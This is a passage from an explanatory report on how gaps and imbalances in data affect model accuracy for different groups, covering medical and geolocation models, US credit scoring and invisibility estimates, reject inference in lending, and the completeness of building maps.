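| Chest X-rays | Patient over or under 60 | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White patient | −0.003 |
| Skin photographs | At random | −0.010 |

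A random division should have a slope of zero, so slopes of about 0.01 in either direction are probably noise. By that standard, excluding older patients or non-White patients from the second round of training did not change how well the X-ray model worked for them. Excluding one image source from that round made the skin model almost 10% less accurate on images from that source. The effects were much smaller when Alloula and colleagues retrained only the model's final step, with a steepest slope of 0.020.

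These models had already seen some members of every group in the first round of training, which may be why leaving a group out of the second round often reduced performance so little. But Alloula and colleagues also trained models from scratch, and again found that performance fell far more for some groups than for others.

A group might depend more on its share of the training data if it was scarce in the first round of training, if the first model did badly on it, or if it had an unusual mix of outcomes. None of these three common explanations predicted the slopes in all the datasets, although the second and third were strong predictors for online comments.

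### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues' own explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. It holds that the more differently a model represents a group from other groups with the same true outcome, the more its performance on that group depends on the group's share of the training data. Their theorem shows only that a group loses little from a smaller share if the representations are almost the same. It does not show that the loss grows as the representations move further apart, which the hypothesis also claims.

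Alloula and colleagues coloured digits red or green and trained a model to decide whether each digit was odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so the model represents red and green digits in much the same way, and a model trained only on red digits does about as well on green ones. But the model has to distinguish a 3 from an 8, so it represents digits below five differently from the rest. The measured separation was about twice as large between these two sets of digits as between the two colours. As a result, the model's accuracy on either set drops sharply as that set's share of the training data falls.

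In the real datasets, groups with greater separation tended to have steeper slopes. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the whole model could change. To test this more directly, Alloula and colleagues used a penalty in the first round of training to push the groups' representations together. Separation fell by about 13%. The slope also fell, as predicted, but only from 0.01 to 0.00, because it was already close to zero.

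The hypothesis also helped predict which changes to the training data would improve two large radiology models. Balancing the data by type of scanner or by view raised average accuracy across groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race did little. If differences in how data is recorded also matter more than demographic differences elsewhere, a district with few records is most at risk when those records also come from a different source or in a different format.

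Alloula and colleagues warn that their work could be misused as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalized groups. They also note that coarse categories can hide a problem. A model may be largely unaffected by the balance of White and non-White patients in its training data and still depend heavily on whether the data include a particular ethnic group within the non-White category. Separation is also hard to measure in small samples, which affected their own results because one skin group had only 60 examples.

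### The same model in different countries

Most researchers cannot afford to train a leading commercial model dozens of times, so they test the finished model on material from different countries. Early work was about object recognition. Shankar and colleagues assessed the geographic diversity of open image collections in 2017, and de Vries and colleagues tested commercial services on household objects from many countries in 2019. Those systems are long out of date. Researchers now often ask a model where a photograph was taken.

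Current models are very good at estimating locations. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference. But a low median can hide large errors in particular regions.

*VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on street scenes from 60 large cities. On average, the models named the right city 48.8% of the time for cities with many millionaires and 41.7% for the rest. The gap was 0.8 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro but 12.5 points for LLaVA, the weakest model. Population mattered more than wealth. The models were right 52.4% of the time for cities of over ten million people and 38.5% for smaller ones.

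Huang and colleagues also tested the models on equal numbers of pictures from ten Nigerian cities. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 43.7% of the time, although only 10% of the pictures came from there. It could usually recognize the country but not the city. One would expect a model that had seen little of the other cities to fall back on the most familiar name, but Lagos is also a sensible guess because it is Nigeria's largest city.

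Such tests show that a model performs unevenly, but they don't prove that its training data are the cause, because countries differ in many other ways. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found better results in North America, Western Europe and Australia, and suggested both richer training data and clearer visual cues as reasons. Within South America, *TimeSpot* (2026) found the highest accuracy in Chile and Brazil, and linked the differences to terrain, altitude and visual variety. For example, a mountain road may offer fewer clues than a city street.

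The test material can also differ in more than location. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that models did 42.7% better on European and American scenes than on Chinese ones. The European and American scenes came from YouTube and the Chinese ones from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, so the difference could reflect the source as well as the region. Later papers have nevertheless cited the figure as a gap between regions.

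Language models show similar differences on text-only tests. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of geographic knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy ranged from 66.4% for North America to 55.8% for East Asia. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of everyday culture with a much wider gap: models correctly answered 79% of questions about the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. *ListQA* (2026) found that models recalled facts about Africa and Asia worst, but this barely affected the overall score because North America accounted for 78% of its questions.

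*MultiGlobeQA* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause, because it gave language models access to missing information while they answered questions. Without help, eight of nine models did better on high-income regions than on low-income ones, by up to 5.8 percentage points. When the models could look facts up in a database, four did better on high-income regions and five did better on low-income ones, roughly as expected if missing knowledge had caused the original gap. But when the models received the relevant facts directly, all nine did worst on low-income regions. The texts about high-income regions were typically 1.4 times as long, so even this test could not separate the effect of a model's familiarity with a region from the effect of how much evidence it received.

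*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) counted the countries named in the captions of three large collections of training images. In one of them, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that named a place. Across all three, the number of captions naming a country had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of its economy. This makes it hard to tell whether a model does badly on a poor country because it was trained on few pictures of it or because of something else associated with poverty.

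A larger share of the data does not always come with better results. South American countries appeared in 1.8% of captions and African countries in 3.8%, yet *ListQA* found that models did well on South America and badly on Africa. Captions and text are different kinds of data, and the South American sample was small, so this comparison is only a reason for caution when inferring performance from counts.

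The kind of information in the data can matter as much as the amount. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained on the same collection, one on images with their captions and the other on images alone. The model trained with captions contained more accurate information about where photographs came from, although the other model was more than ten times larger. Captions add information about each image (columns, in the previous section's terms) rather than more images (rows).

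*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) showed that models also use people's apparent race as a clue to place. The team took 329 photographs, spread evenly over seven parts of the world, and used an image generator to insert a person from one of seven racial categories. Seven models then placed between 16% and 47% fewer photographs within 2,500 km of the right spot. The share for GeoCLIP, a system built for locating photographs, fell from 81.9% to 55.3%. Niccoli and colleagues estimated that about a third of that drop occurred because the person blocked part of the scene or the editing altered it. Most of the rest came from the person's face, clothes and other features.

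The errors often placed photographs in the region associated with the inserted person's race. When a system had not already placed a photograph there, the insertion moved its answer there more than 28% of the time for each of the three dedicated systems, and between 16% and 24% of the time for the four general models. The experiment is good evidence about which clues the models use, because only the picture changed. It doesn't show how they came to rely on those clues, because the training data stayed the same throughout.

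### Why studies disagree about balancing

Researchers disagree about whether balancing the data reliably helps the groups that a model serves worst. Companies reduced their errors after the Gender Shades audit of commercial face analysis by collecting more faces from badly served groups. Alloula and colleagues cite work by Idrissi and colleagues (2022), among others, in which simple rebalancing made models much fairer. But they also cite Weng and colleagues (2023) and Čevora and colleagues (2025), who found cases in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed the same or fell as the training data included more of them.

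Differences in each group's starting share of the training data explain much of the conflict between studies. Going from no examples to a few usually matters far more than going from 30% to 50%. Alloula and colleagues found slopes about twice as steep near 0% and 100% as over the whole range, and Rolf and colleagues found that overall error on images rose sharply only when a group was scarce. A study that starts with a group nearly absent therefore tends to find that balancing helps, while one that starts with a moderately small group may find no effect.

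Groups also differ in how much a model can learn about them from other groups' data. Women's and men's chest X-rays may be similar enough for a model to learn about one from the other, but photographs from two clinics with different cameras may not be. If one group's cases are inherently harder, as with fantasy reviews, equal shares of the training data are the wrong target. Some studies also "balance" a dataset by repeating or reweighting data from the same few people instead of adding new people.

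The sensible default is therefore to collect data on a group that is almost absent from the training data, but to run an experiment before paying to raise a group's share from modest to equal.

### How far the results apply to credit and map data

Credit files are tables, so Mooc and Adult are the closest of these datasets to lending. Results on them suggest that a group's share of the training data matters less for tables than for images, and that reweighting has little effect. But neither dataset is about loans, and both have the same columns for everyone, so they can't show the effect of credit files that hold little information about some borrowers.

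The experiments also remove people at random, so the members of a group who remain in the training set still resemble the whole group on average. With selective labels, the remaining members may not be representative, so the experiments could understate the harm to groups that lenders often refuse. The experiments rely on a test set with a known answer for everyone, which lenders don't have.

Image experiments are a better guide to software that finds buildings or roads in aerial photographs. Image source had a large effect in these experiments, which suggests that such software could fail in a region photographed with a different camera or in a different season, even if the buildings are similar. *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) found that one method of locating photographs worked best where its dataset was densest, but the study did not vary the density to test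 whether that was the cause.

The evidence that some groups can safely be left out of training data doesn't apply to services that look up records directly. A trained model can sometimes handle a place missing from its training data because the place resembles others, but a navigation service can't send a driver down a street missing from its map, however completely the map covers the next town.

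## Lending: evidence from credit records

In the United States, banks, card companies and other lenders report on their customers' accounts to three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A bureau matches each report to a person and adds it to that person's file. When the person applies for a loan, the lender retrieves the file and usually applies a trained model that turns it into a score predicting how likely the person is to repay. The lender considers that score alongside income, other debts and, for a mortgage, the value of the home.

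A credit score is a prediction of default, which usually means falling at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. Scoring companies convert the predicted odds into points. Suppose that at 600 points ten people repay for every one who defaults, and that each additional 40 points doubles that ratio. At 680 points the ratio is 40 to one, and the predicted chance of default is 2.4%, compared with about 9% at 600.

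A person can drop out of this process before a lender compares scores. Someone who pays for everything in cash gives lenders nothing to report. Someone who borrows from a payday lender may repay every loan and still have no file, because such lenders often don't report to the main bureaus. A bureau can also fail to match a report to the right person, which leaves part of their history in a separate "fragment" file. Scoring models also give no score to a file with too little payment history or no recent activity. Better training data would not help anyone who drops out at these stages, because the model has no usable file to score.

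### How many Americans have no score

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, estimated that about 26 million American adults were credit invisible in December 2010, meaning that they had no record at a nationwide credit bureau. This was the standard estimate for ten years, until the agency cut it from 25.9 million to 13.5 million in June 2025. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, attributed the overestimate to a gap in the agency's own data.

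The CFPB could not directly count "credit invisibles", adults without credit records, so it subtracted the number of credit records from the number of adults in the census. It estimated the number of records from a sample of one in 48, counting each sampled record as 48. The sample turned out to lack records that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, and each record wrongly left out added 48 people to the count of credit invisibles.

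A smaller mistake in the 2015 report had the opposite effect, making the invisible share too low. The report treated people as having a credit record even if that record contained only inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. Correcting this alone would have raised the invisible share from 11.0% of adults to 12.0%. With a new sample that included the missing kinds of record, the share fell to 5.8%.

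| Share of US adults | 2010, original estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record with too little history to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Record with no recent activity, so no score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction halved the estimated size of the invisible group, but it makes little difference to most of the people it removed. They had a record but no score, and a lender that requires a score will still turn them away. The share of adults without a score in 2010 barely changed, from 19.3% to 18.4%. By 2020 it was 12.5%, or about 32 million people. Of these, 7.0 million had no record at all, and the rest, 9.8% of all adults, had a record that the model could not score.

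These figures are approximate. To avoid counting anyone twice, Kambara and Luce discarded records that disappeared within four years, assuming they were fragments. The estimate of credit invisibles is too high if some of those records belonged to people with no other file, and too low if some fragments lasted longer than four years. The number of unscored people also depends on the scoring model, because each company sets its own minimum for scoring a record.

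The 2015 report is also the usual source for racial and neighbourhood differences. It estimated that about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults were credit invisible, compared with 9% of White and Asian adults. A further 13% of Black adults and 12% of Hispanic adults had unscored records, compared with 7% of White adults. Almost 30% of adults in low-income neighbourhoods were credit invisible, compared with 4% in upper-income neighbourhoods.

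Those breakdowns are no longer reliable. They imply a national total of 11.0%, so they can't all be right if the true total was 5.8%. Kambara and Luce left new breakdowns by group and place to future work. Halving each figure might not correct them, because the records missing from the old sample may not have been spread evenly. For example, if records with only debts in collection were more common in poor neighbourhoods, the correction would have reclassified more people there from invisible to unscored. The neighbourhood gap in invisibility would then be smaller than the 2015 report estimated, and the gap in unscored records would be larger.

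### How accurate scores are for people who have them

A person can have a credit score that predicts very little. Blattner and Nelson tested a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, on mortgage applicants. They linked TransUnion records of 50 million people between 2009 and 2017 with property deeds and a marketing database. The records did not include race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. They treated a mortgage lender's inquiry as an application, and treated the application as refused if no new mortgage appeared over the next three quarters. Some of the people they counted as refused may have changed their minds.

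To get round the problem of selective labels, Blattner and Nelson looked at refused applicants' other debts. They could check whether someone who didn't get a mortgage later fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan, because more than 90% of all applicants had at least one other loan or credit card. Among people who did get mortgages, defaults on these other debts were closely related to mortgage defaults. This measure is imperfect, since a family short of money may pay the mortgage and miss credit card payments, but it provides an outcome for almost everyone.

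The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, or 7% lower. Given one applicant who will default and one who won't, the score therefore ranks them wrongly about 14% of the time if both are non-minority applicants and about 20% of the time if both are minority applicants. The AUC was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else. The gaps tended to be smaller among approved applicants, so a lender that checks a score only on its own borrowers is likely to underestimate these gaps.

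Blattner and Nelson found that the data included enough minority applicants but too little information about each one. They built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, 23% of them from minorities, using up to 219 details from each file. Scoring companies use a single model for everyone, but training a separate model for each group had almost no effect on the gap in accuracy. The separate models gave similar weight to the same details, which suggests that a late payment, for instance, means much the same for both groups. The number of minority applicants didn't explain the gap either, since a model for non-minority applicants did about as well when its training data was cut to the size of the minority sample.

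The contents of the files made a much bigger difference. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Blattner told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a single default several years ago may reveal little about the future. A thin file contains little other information to weigh against such a default.

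Blattner and Nelson also used bank examinations to estimate the noise in credit scores. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, US regulators check whether banks lend enough in low- and moderate-income areas. They examine larger banks about every two years and smaller ones about every five. Banks approve more loans in the months before an examination, and its date is unrelated to how creditworthy local people are at the time. The additional borrowers are therefore people whom the bank would normally have narrowly refused. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is 30%.

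The difference in default rates between marginal borrowers, whom a lender only just approved, and its other borrowers indicates how much the lender knows. If it had no useful information, both groups would default equally often. The better its information, the riskier the marginal borrowers are compared with the rest. Blattner and Nelson combined this measurement with others, such as how steeply default rates fall as scores rise, to produce the estimate used earlier that scores are 2.2 times as noisy for minority applicants.

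That estimate implies an AUC gap of 5% for minority applicants, reasonably close to the 7% found using other loans. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the gap is real. The result for low-income applicants is less certain because examinations had a weaker effect on lending to them. The examination method also covers only refinancing loans in lower-income areas, and first-time buyers may be different.

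### What more precise scores would change

Blattner and Nelson used these estimates to simulate a mortgage market in which scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. In the actual market, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. In the simulation, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders refusing fewer people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

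The approval rate for low-income applicants rose far less, by 0.8 percentage points, partly because better information also led lenders to refuse some people they had been approving by mistake. The paper's summary describes a reduction of about half for "disadvantaged groups", but for approval rates this is true only of minority applicants.

The simulation assumes that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is and that competition keeps their expected profits at zero. It also leaves out interest rates. Nobody has a way to make scores equally precise in practice, so the simulation is mainly useful for showing that noise could account for a large part of the approval gap. In another simulation, lenders could use only credit scores, and wrongful refusals became more unequal. Other information that lenders collect, such as deposit size, evidently makes up for some of what is missing from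 credit files.

### The unexplained half of the accuracy gap

To find out how much of the accuracy gap came from the contents of people's files, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by whether the file was thin, whether it included a mortgage and how serious any past defaults were. Minority applicants were more often in categories where scores predict poorly, and this explained 46% of their accuracy gap, as measured by AUC. For low-income applicants the figure was 53%.

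Thin files alone probably explain less than 46% of the gap, because the nine categories mix thin files with files that record past defaults. Scores are less accurate for people who have defaulted before, with an AUC of 0.72 after a severe default compared with 0.82 for people with clean files, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have a severe default on record. This lower accuracy is not necessarily due to missing data, since a file that contains an old default may be long, detailed and correct.

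Most of the unexplained half came from people with no past defaults. In the May 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and Nelson offered two reasons: some lenders don't report defaults to the main bureaus, and some groups' defaults are inherently harder to predict. For the June 2021 revision, they added payday-loan records from a specialist bureau to their models, but the gap did not narrow. They now thought unstable income was the most likely explanation. Earlier research had found that the earnings of minority and low-income workers rise and fall more with the economy, and in Blattner and Nelson's data these groups were more likely to default after a clean record.

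If people default because they unexpectedly lose their jobs, a fuller record of past payments will not predict those defaults, so this part of the gap fails the working test for missing data. But the evidence for this is indirect, and payday loans are only one thing a credit file leaves out. Blattner and Nelson say that bank-account data might help. A bank statement can't predict a layoff, but it can show whether someone has enough savings to keep paying after one. How much of the error is irreducible therefore depends on which records a lender could obtain.

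### Risk, discrimination and history

Real differences in risk can also cause approval rates to differ. Blattner and Nelson estimated that minority and low-income applicants had a higher average risk of default, which helps explain why equally precise credit scores closed only half of the racial approval gap. That higher risk may result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in hiring, but a complete credit file would not remove it.

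Another possibility is that lenders hold minority applicants to a stricter standard. If they did, minority borrowers who were only just approved would default less often than other borrowers who were only just approved. In the bank-examination data, the default rate was 6.9% for these minority borrowers and 6.3% for the others. This is no sign of a stricter standard, at least for refinancing loans in the areas studied. It does not rule out discrimination in interest rates, or against people whom a loan officer discourages from applying.

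Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025) examined interest rates at a US online lending platform that makes all its decisions automatically. They reasoned that if a lender sets rates according to risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Across 79,251 personal loans from 2019, the annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform had aimed for above-average returns from Black borrowers and men because it considered them riskier, so the low returns were not deliberate.

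The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, which did not include race or gender. The model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, though using them would break US fair-lending law. Leaving them out favoured Black borrowers, who paid less than their risk implied, and disadvantaged women.

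This result need not contradict Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models made little difference, because the two studies measured different things. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people. Suppose a model underestimates every Black borrower's risk by two percentage points. The error doesn't change how they rank against each other, so the model's AUC for the group stays the same, but interest rates based on its estimates would be too low. Coots and colleagues' evidence on profits also covers only people who received loans from a single company.

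More advanced models can widen racial gaps in lending. Suppose a simple model gives each of 100 borrowers a 10% chance of default, and a more flexible one gives 50 of them 5% and the other 50 15%. The average risk is the same, but half of the borrowers gain and half lose. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their simulated market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between groups. They attributed this mainly to the models' flexibility, and much less to the models inferring borrowers' race from other details.

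Their comparison can't show whether the people who lost had thin files or were actually riskier, since either would produce the same pattern. But it weakens the hope that better algorithms will make up for poor records. Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models had much the same accuracy gap as their simple one.

Historical bias is the hardest of these explanations to separate from missing data, because past refusals can leave a file thin today. Scores are more accurate for people who have had a mortgage, and minority consumers are less likely to have had one. If lenders refused them in the past, the missing mortgage record is both a gap in the data and a result of discrimination. When someone defaults after a layoff, however, the file is complete and records a real misfortune. The contents of people's files explain half of the accuracy gap, and Blattner and Nelson caution that this makes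 the history behind those files more important.

### What happens when lenders get more data

The natural remedy for credit files that contain too little data is to add more. The largest current attempt is in US mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, long required a score from a single model, Classic FICO. Since September 2026, all their approved lenders may use VantageScore 4.0 instead, according to *Credit Scores*, a page by FHFA, the agency that regulates the two companies. VantageScore 4.0 uses rent payments and trended data, which track how a person's balances change over time.

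Lenders have adopted the new score quickly. Lenders in a 50-member pilot that began in May 2026 used it for more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac packaged into securities (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). In September, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included it, although some lenders request both scores. FICO 10T, a rival model that also uses rent and trended data, will take longer. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac plan to accept it from all lenders in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both new scores from January 2027.

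Rent payments help only if someone reports them. When the regulator approved the two models in 2022, ABA Banking Journal noted that they would use rent, utility and telecom payments "when available". A tenant whose landlord reports nothing has the same thin file as before. If large property companies report and small landlords don't, the new models could create a gap in scores between two groups of equally reliable tenants.

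So far, the reported benefits are mostly industry anecdotes. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers whose score was 642 with Classic FICO and 708 with VantageScore. Rocket Mortgage reported average savings of $1,600 at closing, counting only borrowers who saved money with the new score. But Ali Ault, a loan originator quoted by Once, said that people with thicker files, including Ault, could get a lower score from VantageScore 4.0 than from Classic FICO. None of these reports compares approvals or defaults by race.

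A higher score is also not necessarily more accurate. Lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. Suppose a borrower's true creditworthiness merits a score of 680, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher of the two will average about 691, so a lender that always picks the higher score will approve more people even if VantageScore 4.0 contains no better information.

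The regulator says the new models predict default better than Classic FICO. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published scores for tens of millions of past loans so that others can test the models. But all of those loans went to applicants whom lenders had approved, and accuracy gaps tend to be smaller among approved applicants. The published data therefore can't be used to measure how well the new scores work for the people they are most supposed to help. Blattner and Nelson's results can't be used for this either, because they tested the previous version of VantageScore.

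Lenders can also use bank-account records. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, studied six lenders in 2019 and found that measures of cash flow generally predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores. These measures are therefore promising for people with no score, but the finding doesn't show that they narrow racial gaps. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited already combined traditional and non-traditional data, and a model trained on the same inputs still misjudged the risk of two large groups.

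Lenders have more need of other data where credit bureaus cover fewer people. Fewer than half of adults in Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda had an account at a financial institution in 2021, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). Digital lenders in these countries increasingly rely on records of phone use, behaviour in apps and earlier small loans. The paper cites Björkegren and Grissen (2020), who found that phone records predicted the repayment of small loans in Latin America.

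Kanziga and colleagues' East African model reached an AUC of 0.869, but it predicted who had a bank account rather than who would repay a loan. They chose that outcome because no public African dataset on loan defaults included enough detail about borrowers' gender, education and location. The result therefore can't show whether such data would let lenders approve more people safely.

### Objections to collecting more

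A bank statement can show where someone worships, which doctor they see and whom they support, and a lender doesn't need to know most of this. Supporters of alternative data reply that people can choose whether to share it, and that a lender can ask for a summary, such as an average balance, instead of every transaction.

Letting people choose whether to share their payment records protects their privacy less than it seems to. Suppose that 1,000 renters have no credit file, and that 900 of them pay on time while 100 fall behind. If 300 of the reliable renters share their records, the remaining 700 still include all 100 who fall behind. Unreliable payers now make up about 14% of those who share nothing, up from 10%, and a lender that notices this may refuse more of them. People who value their privacy then face growing pressure to give it up. A regulator could forbid lenders to penalize people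 for not sharing, but lenders would then have to ignore a real difference in risk.

New records can also hurt people directly by adding negative marks. Many of the people whom the CFPB reclassified in 2025 had files with only closed accounts or debts in collection, and Kambara and Luce note that such files are unlikely to hold enough information for a score. Having a credit file had probably done little to help these people borrow. A missed utility bill also matters more when a file is thin. Blattner and Nelson cite research in which the average payday loan applicant was already behind on more than half of their balances with mainstream lenders. For such applicants, additional records may mostly confirm the payment problems already on file.

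One answer is to report only on-time payments. This spares people the negative marks but makes an empty file harder to interpret, because the person may have missed payments or never joined the scheme. The arithmetic of the 1,000 renters applies here too. Another answer is that negative information can protect borrowers, since a lender that knows someone is struggling may not offer them a loan they couldn't repay.

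Whether a first loan helps depends on its cost. Lenders may offer mainly expensive credit to people with new or low scores, and a default would leave those borrowers worse off than having no file. M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that lends small sums by mobile phone, provides some counter-evidence. Kanziga and colleagues report a 2019 study by Bharadwaj and others, which found that 34% of eligible people took loans. Access to the loans made people about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essential spending after a loss of income. The loans helped in emergencies, but this is weak evidence that a high-interest credit card would help an American renter.

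Decisions based on unusual data can also be hard to explain to the people they affect. Kanziga and colleagues' model adds a machine-learning correction to a simple scorecard. The correction played a large part in the result 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more often for people with at most primary education than for those with more. People with little conventional data may therefore find it hardest to learn why a lender refused them, and so to challenge a mistake.

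### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. In the simplest version, a lender trains a model on approved applicants and uses it to score those it refused. *AI-BAAM* (2025) did this for small businesses in Malaysia, using their bank statement data. The model rated 256 of 264 refused applicants as high risk and none as low risk, which the paper presents as evidence that the refusals were justified.

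That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. If the lender and the model both overestimate the risk of lending to, say, market traders with irregular deposits, their assessments will match even though both are wrong.

A more elaborate method assigns likely outcomes to some refused applicants, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this in *Fighting Sampling Bias* and found that it had only modest potential to improve a model. They saw much more promise in correcting how lenders evaluate their models to reflect all applicants, not just approved ones. A lender that compares two models only on its existing borrowers can easily choose the one that works worse for other applicants.

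A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. If it had accepted everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 1.7% to 61%, because the outcomes of the rejected applications are unknown. An earlier analysis used a statistical correction to estimate those outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by one of the same analysts, reproduces that analysis and concludes that the bank's data cannot identify the bias the correction was meant to remove.

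The "shadow variable" of the title is a characteristic that helps to predict default but has no separate influence on whether the bank accepts an applicant. An analyst can in principle use it to estimate repayment rates among refused applicants from data on accepted ones. But a bank that wants to avoid defaults will use every good predictor it has, so a strong shadow variable is hard to find. The German bank used a scorecard of 13 characteristics. If the available variable barely predicts default, many different repayment rates among refused applicants fit the data equally well.

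The German study also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of defaulters it identifies, falls sharply. This can happen because defaults are rare. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that predicts everyone will repay is 96% accurate but identifies no defaulters.

In trial lending, a lender approves a few applicants whom its model would refuse, so that it can observe their outcomes instead of estimating them. Suppose the model would refuse 10,000 applicants a year, and the lender makes small loans to 400 of them, chosen at random. If 80 default, the estimated default rate among applicants the model would refuse is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. At a loss of $1,500 per default, the trial costs $120,000, minus the interest that the other 320 borrowers pay.

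The 400 applicants need to be chosen at random. If loan officers choose them, they will favour people who seem safer than their files suggest, which brings back the problem of selective labels. A small group also needs more than its proportional share of the trial. If 5% of refused applicants live in rural areas, only about 20 of the 400 loans will go to them, and the margin of error for rural applicants will be about 18 points. With 200 rural loans, it would be less than 6 points.

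A lender that makes trial loans to applicants it would usually reject can limit the harm to those who default by keeping the loans small and cheap. The extra loans that US banks make before a Community Reinvestment Act examination are in effect an unplanned trial. But they go to people who were already close to approval, so they provide little information about applicants far below a bank's usual cutoff.

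## Maps: evidence from comparing datasets with the ground

Researchers have measured gaps in maps far more directly than gaps in credit files, because anyone with a sharp enough photograph can check whether a building is missing from a map, whereas a lender can rarely find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The results bear on three separate claims: that a map is incomplete, that a model trained on it makes more errors, and that residents get worse service as a result.

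Comparing a map with the ground can show only that the map is incomplete. The large studies of building maps did not vary a model's training data or track what happened to residents. Most of them compare regions, income levels, or urban and rural areas. The only direct evidence about race comes from research on the mobile game Pokémon Go.

### How gaps pass from one map to another

Maps of buildings come from three main sources. Volunteers trace outlines from satellite images for OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. Governments publish survey and property records, although many lack the money to keep them current. Companies such as Google and Microsoft train models to detect buildings in satellite images.

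*Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how most global maps combine these sources. Overture Maps merges outlines from OpenStreetMap and other datasets. The Global Building Atlas merges outlines from OpenStreetMap, Google and Microsoft with the results of its own model, which was trained largely on OpenStreetMap outlines. Microsoft's TEMPO, which estimates how much of each small square of land is built up, was trained on data from Google and Overture.

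A map compiled from other sources, as Overture is from OpenStreetMap and others, will lack any village that all of them lack. Gaps have a less predictable effect when a map is used to train a model. If the map omits 40 of the 100 houses in a training image, 40 roofs are labelled as something else, and the model may become less likely to mark similar roofs. But it may still find the missing houses, because others in the training data are labelled correctly. Lahrichi and colleagues found TEMPO more accurate than Overture in both Africa and Asia, although Overture was one of TEMPO's sources.

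An incomplete map is also a poor test of a model that detects buildings. Suppose a map shows 60 of a town's 100 houses, and a model correctly finds 90, including 54 of the 60 on the map. The other 36 would count as errors because the map omits them, and a developer who trusted the map might then adjust the model to find fewer buildings.

Li and Knoblauch (2026) argue in *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* that a model trained mainly on American and European buildings will fail in densely packed informal settlements in Sub-Saharan Africa. This is plausible, since changing the source of the training images had a large effect in the experiments on skin photographs. But theirs is a position paper, and they did not test the claim by training models on different shares of African buildings.

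### How complete OpenStreetMap is

Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*, estimated how much of the building area in 13,189 urban centres, home to about half the world's population, was mapped in OpenStreetMap. The map contained more than 80% of the building area in centres with 16% of the urban population, but less than 20% in centres with 48% of that population. Centres were 24% complete on average, with regional averages ranging from 71% in Europe and Central Asia to 9% in South Asia.

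No complete map of the world's buildings exists to compare with OpenStreetMap, so Herfort and colleagues estimated how much building area such a map would show. They divided the urban centres into squares of about one square kilometre. For roughly half the centres, they had building outlines from governments or from Microsoft's detection model. They used these outlines to train another model to predict the building area in a square from its population, night-time lights, land cover, roads and level of human development. Completeness is the building area in OpenStreetMap divided by the predicted area. If a city has 2 square kilometres of buildings in OpenStreetMap and a predicted 10, its completeness is 20%.

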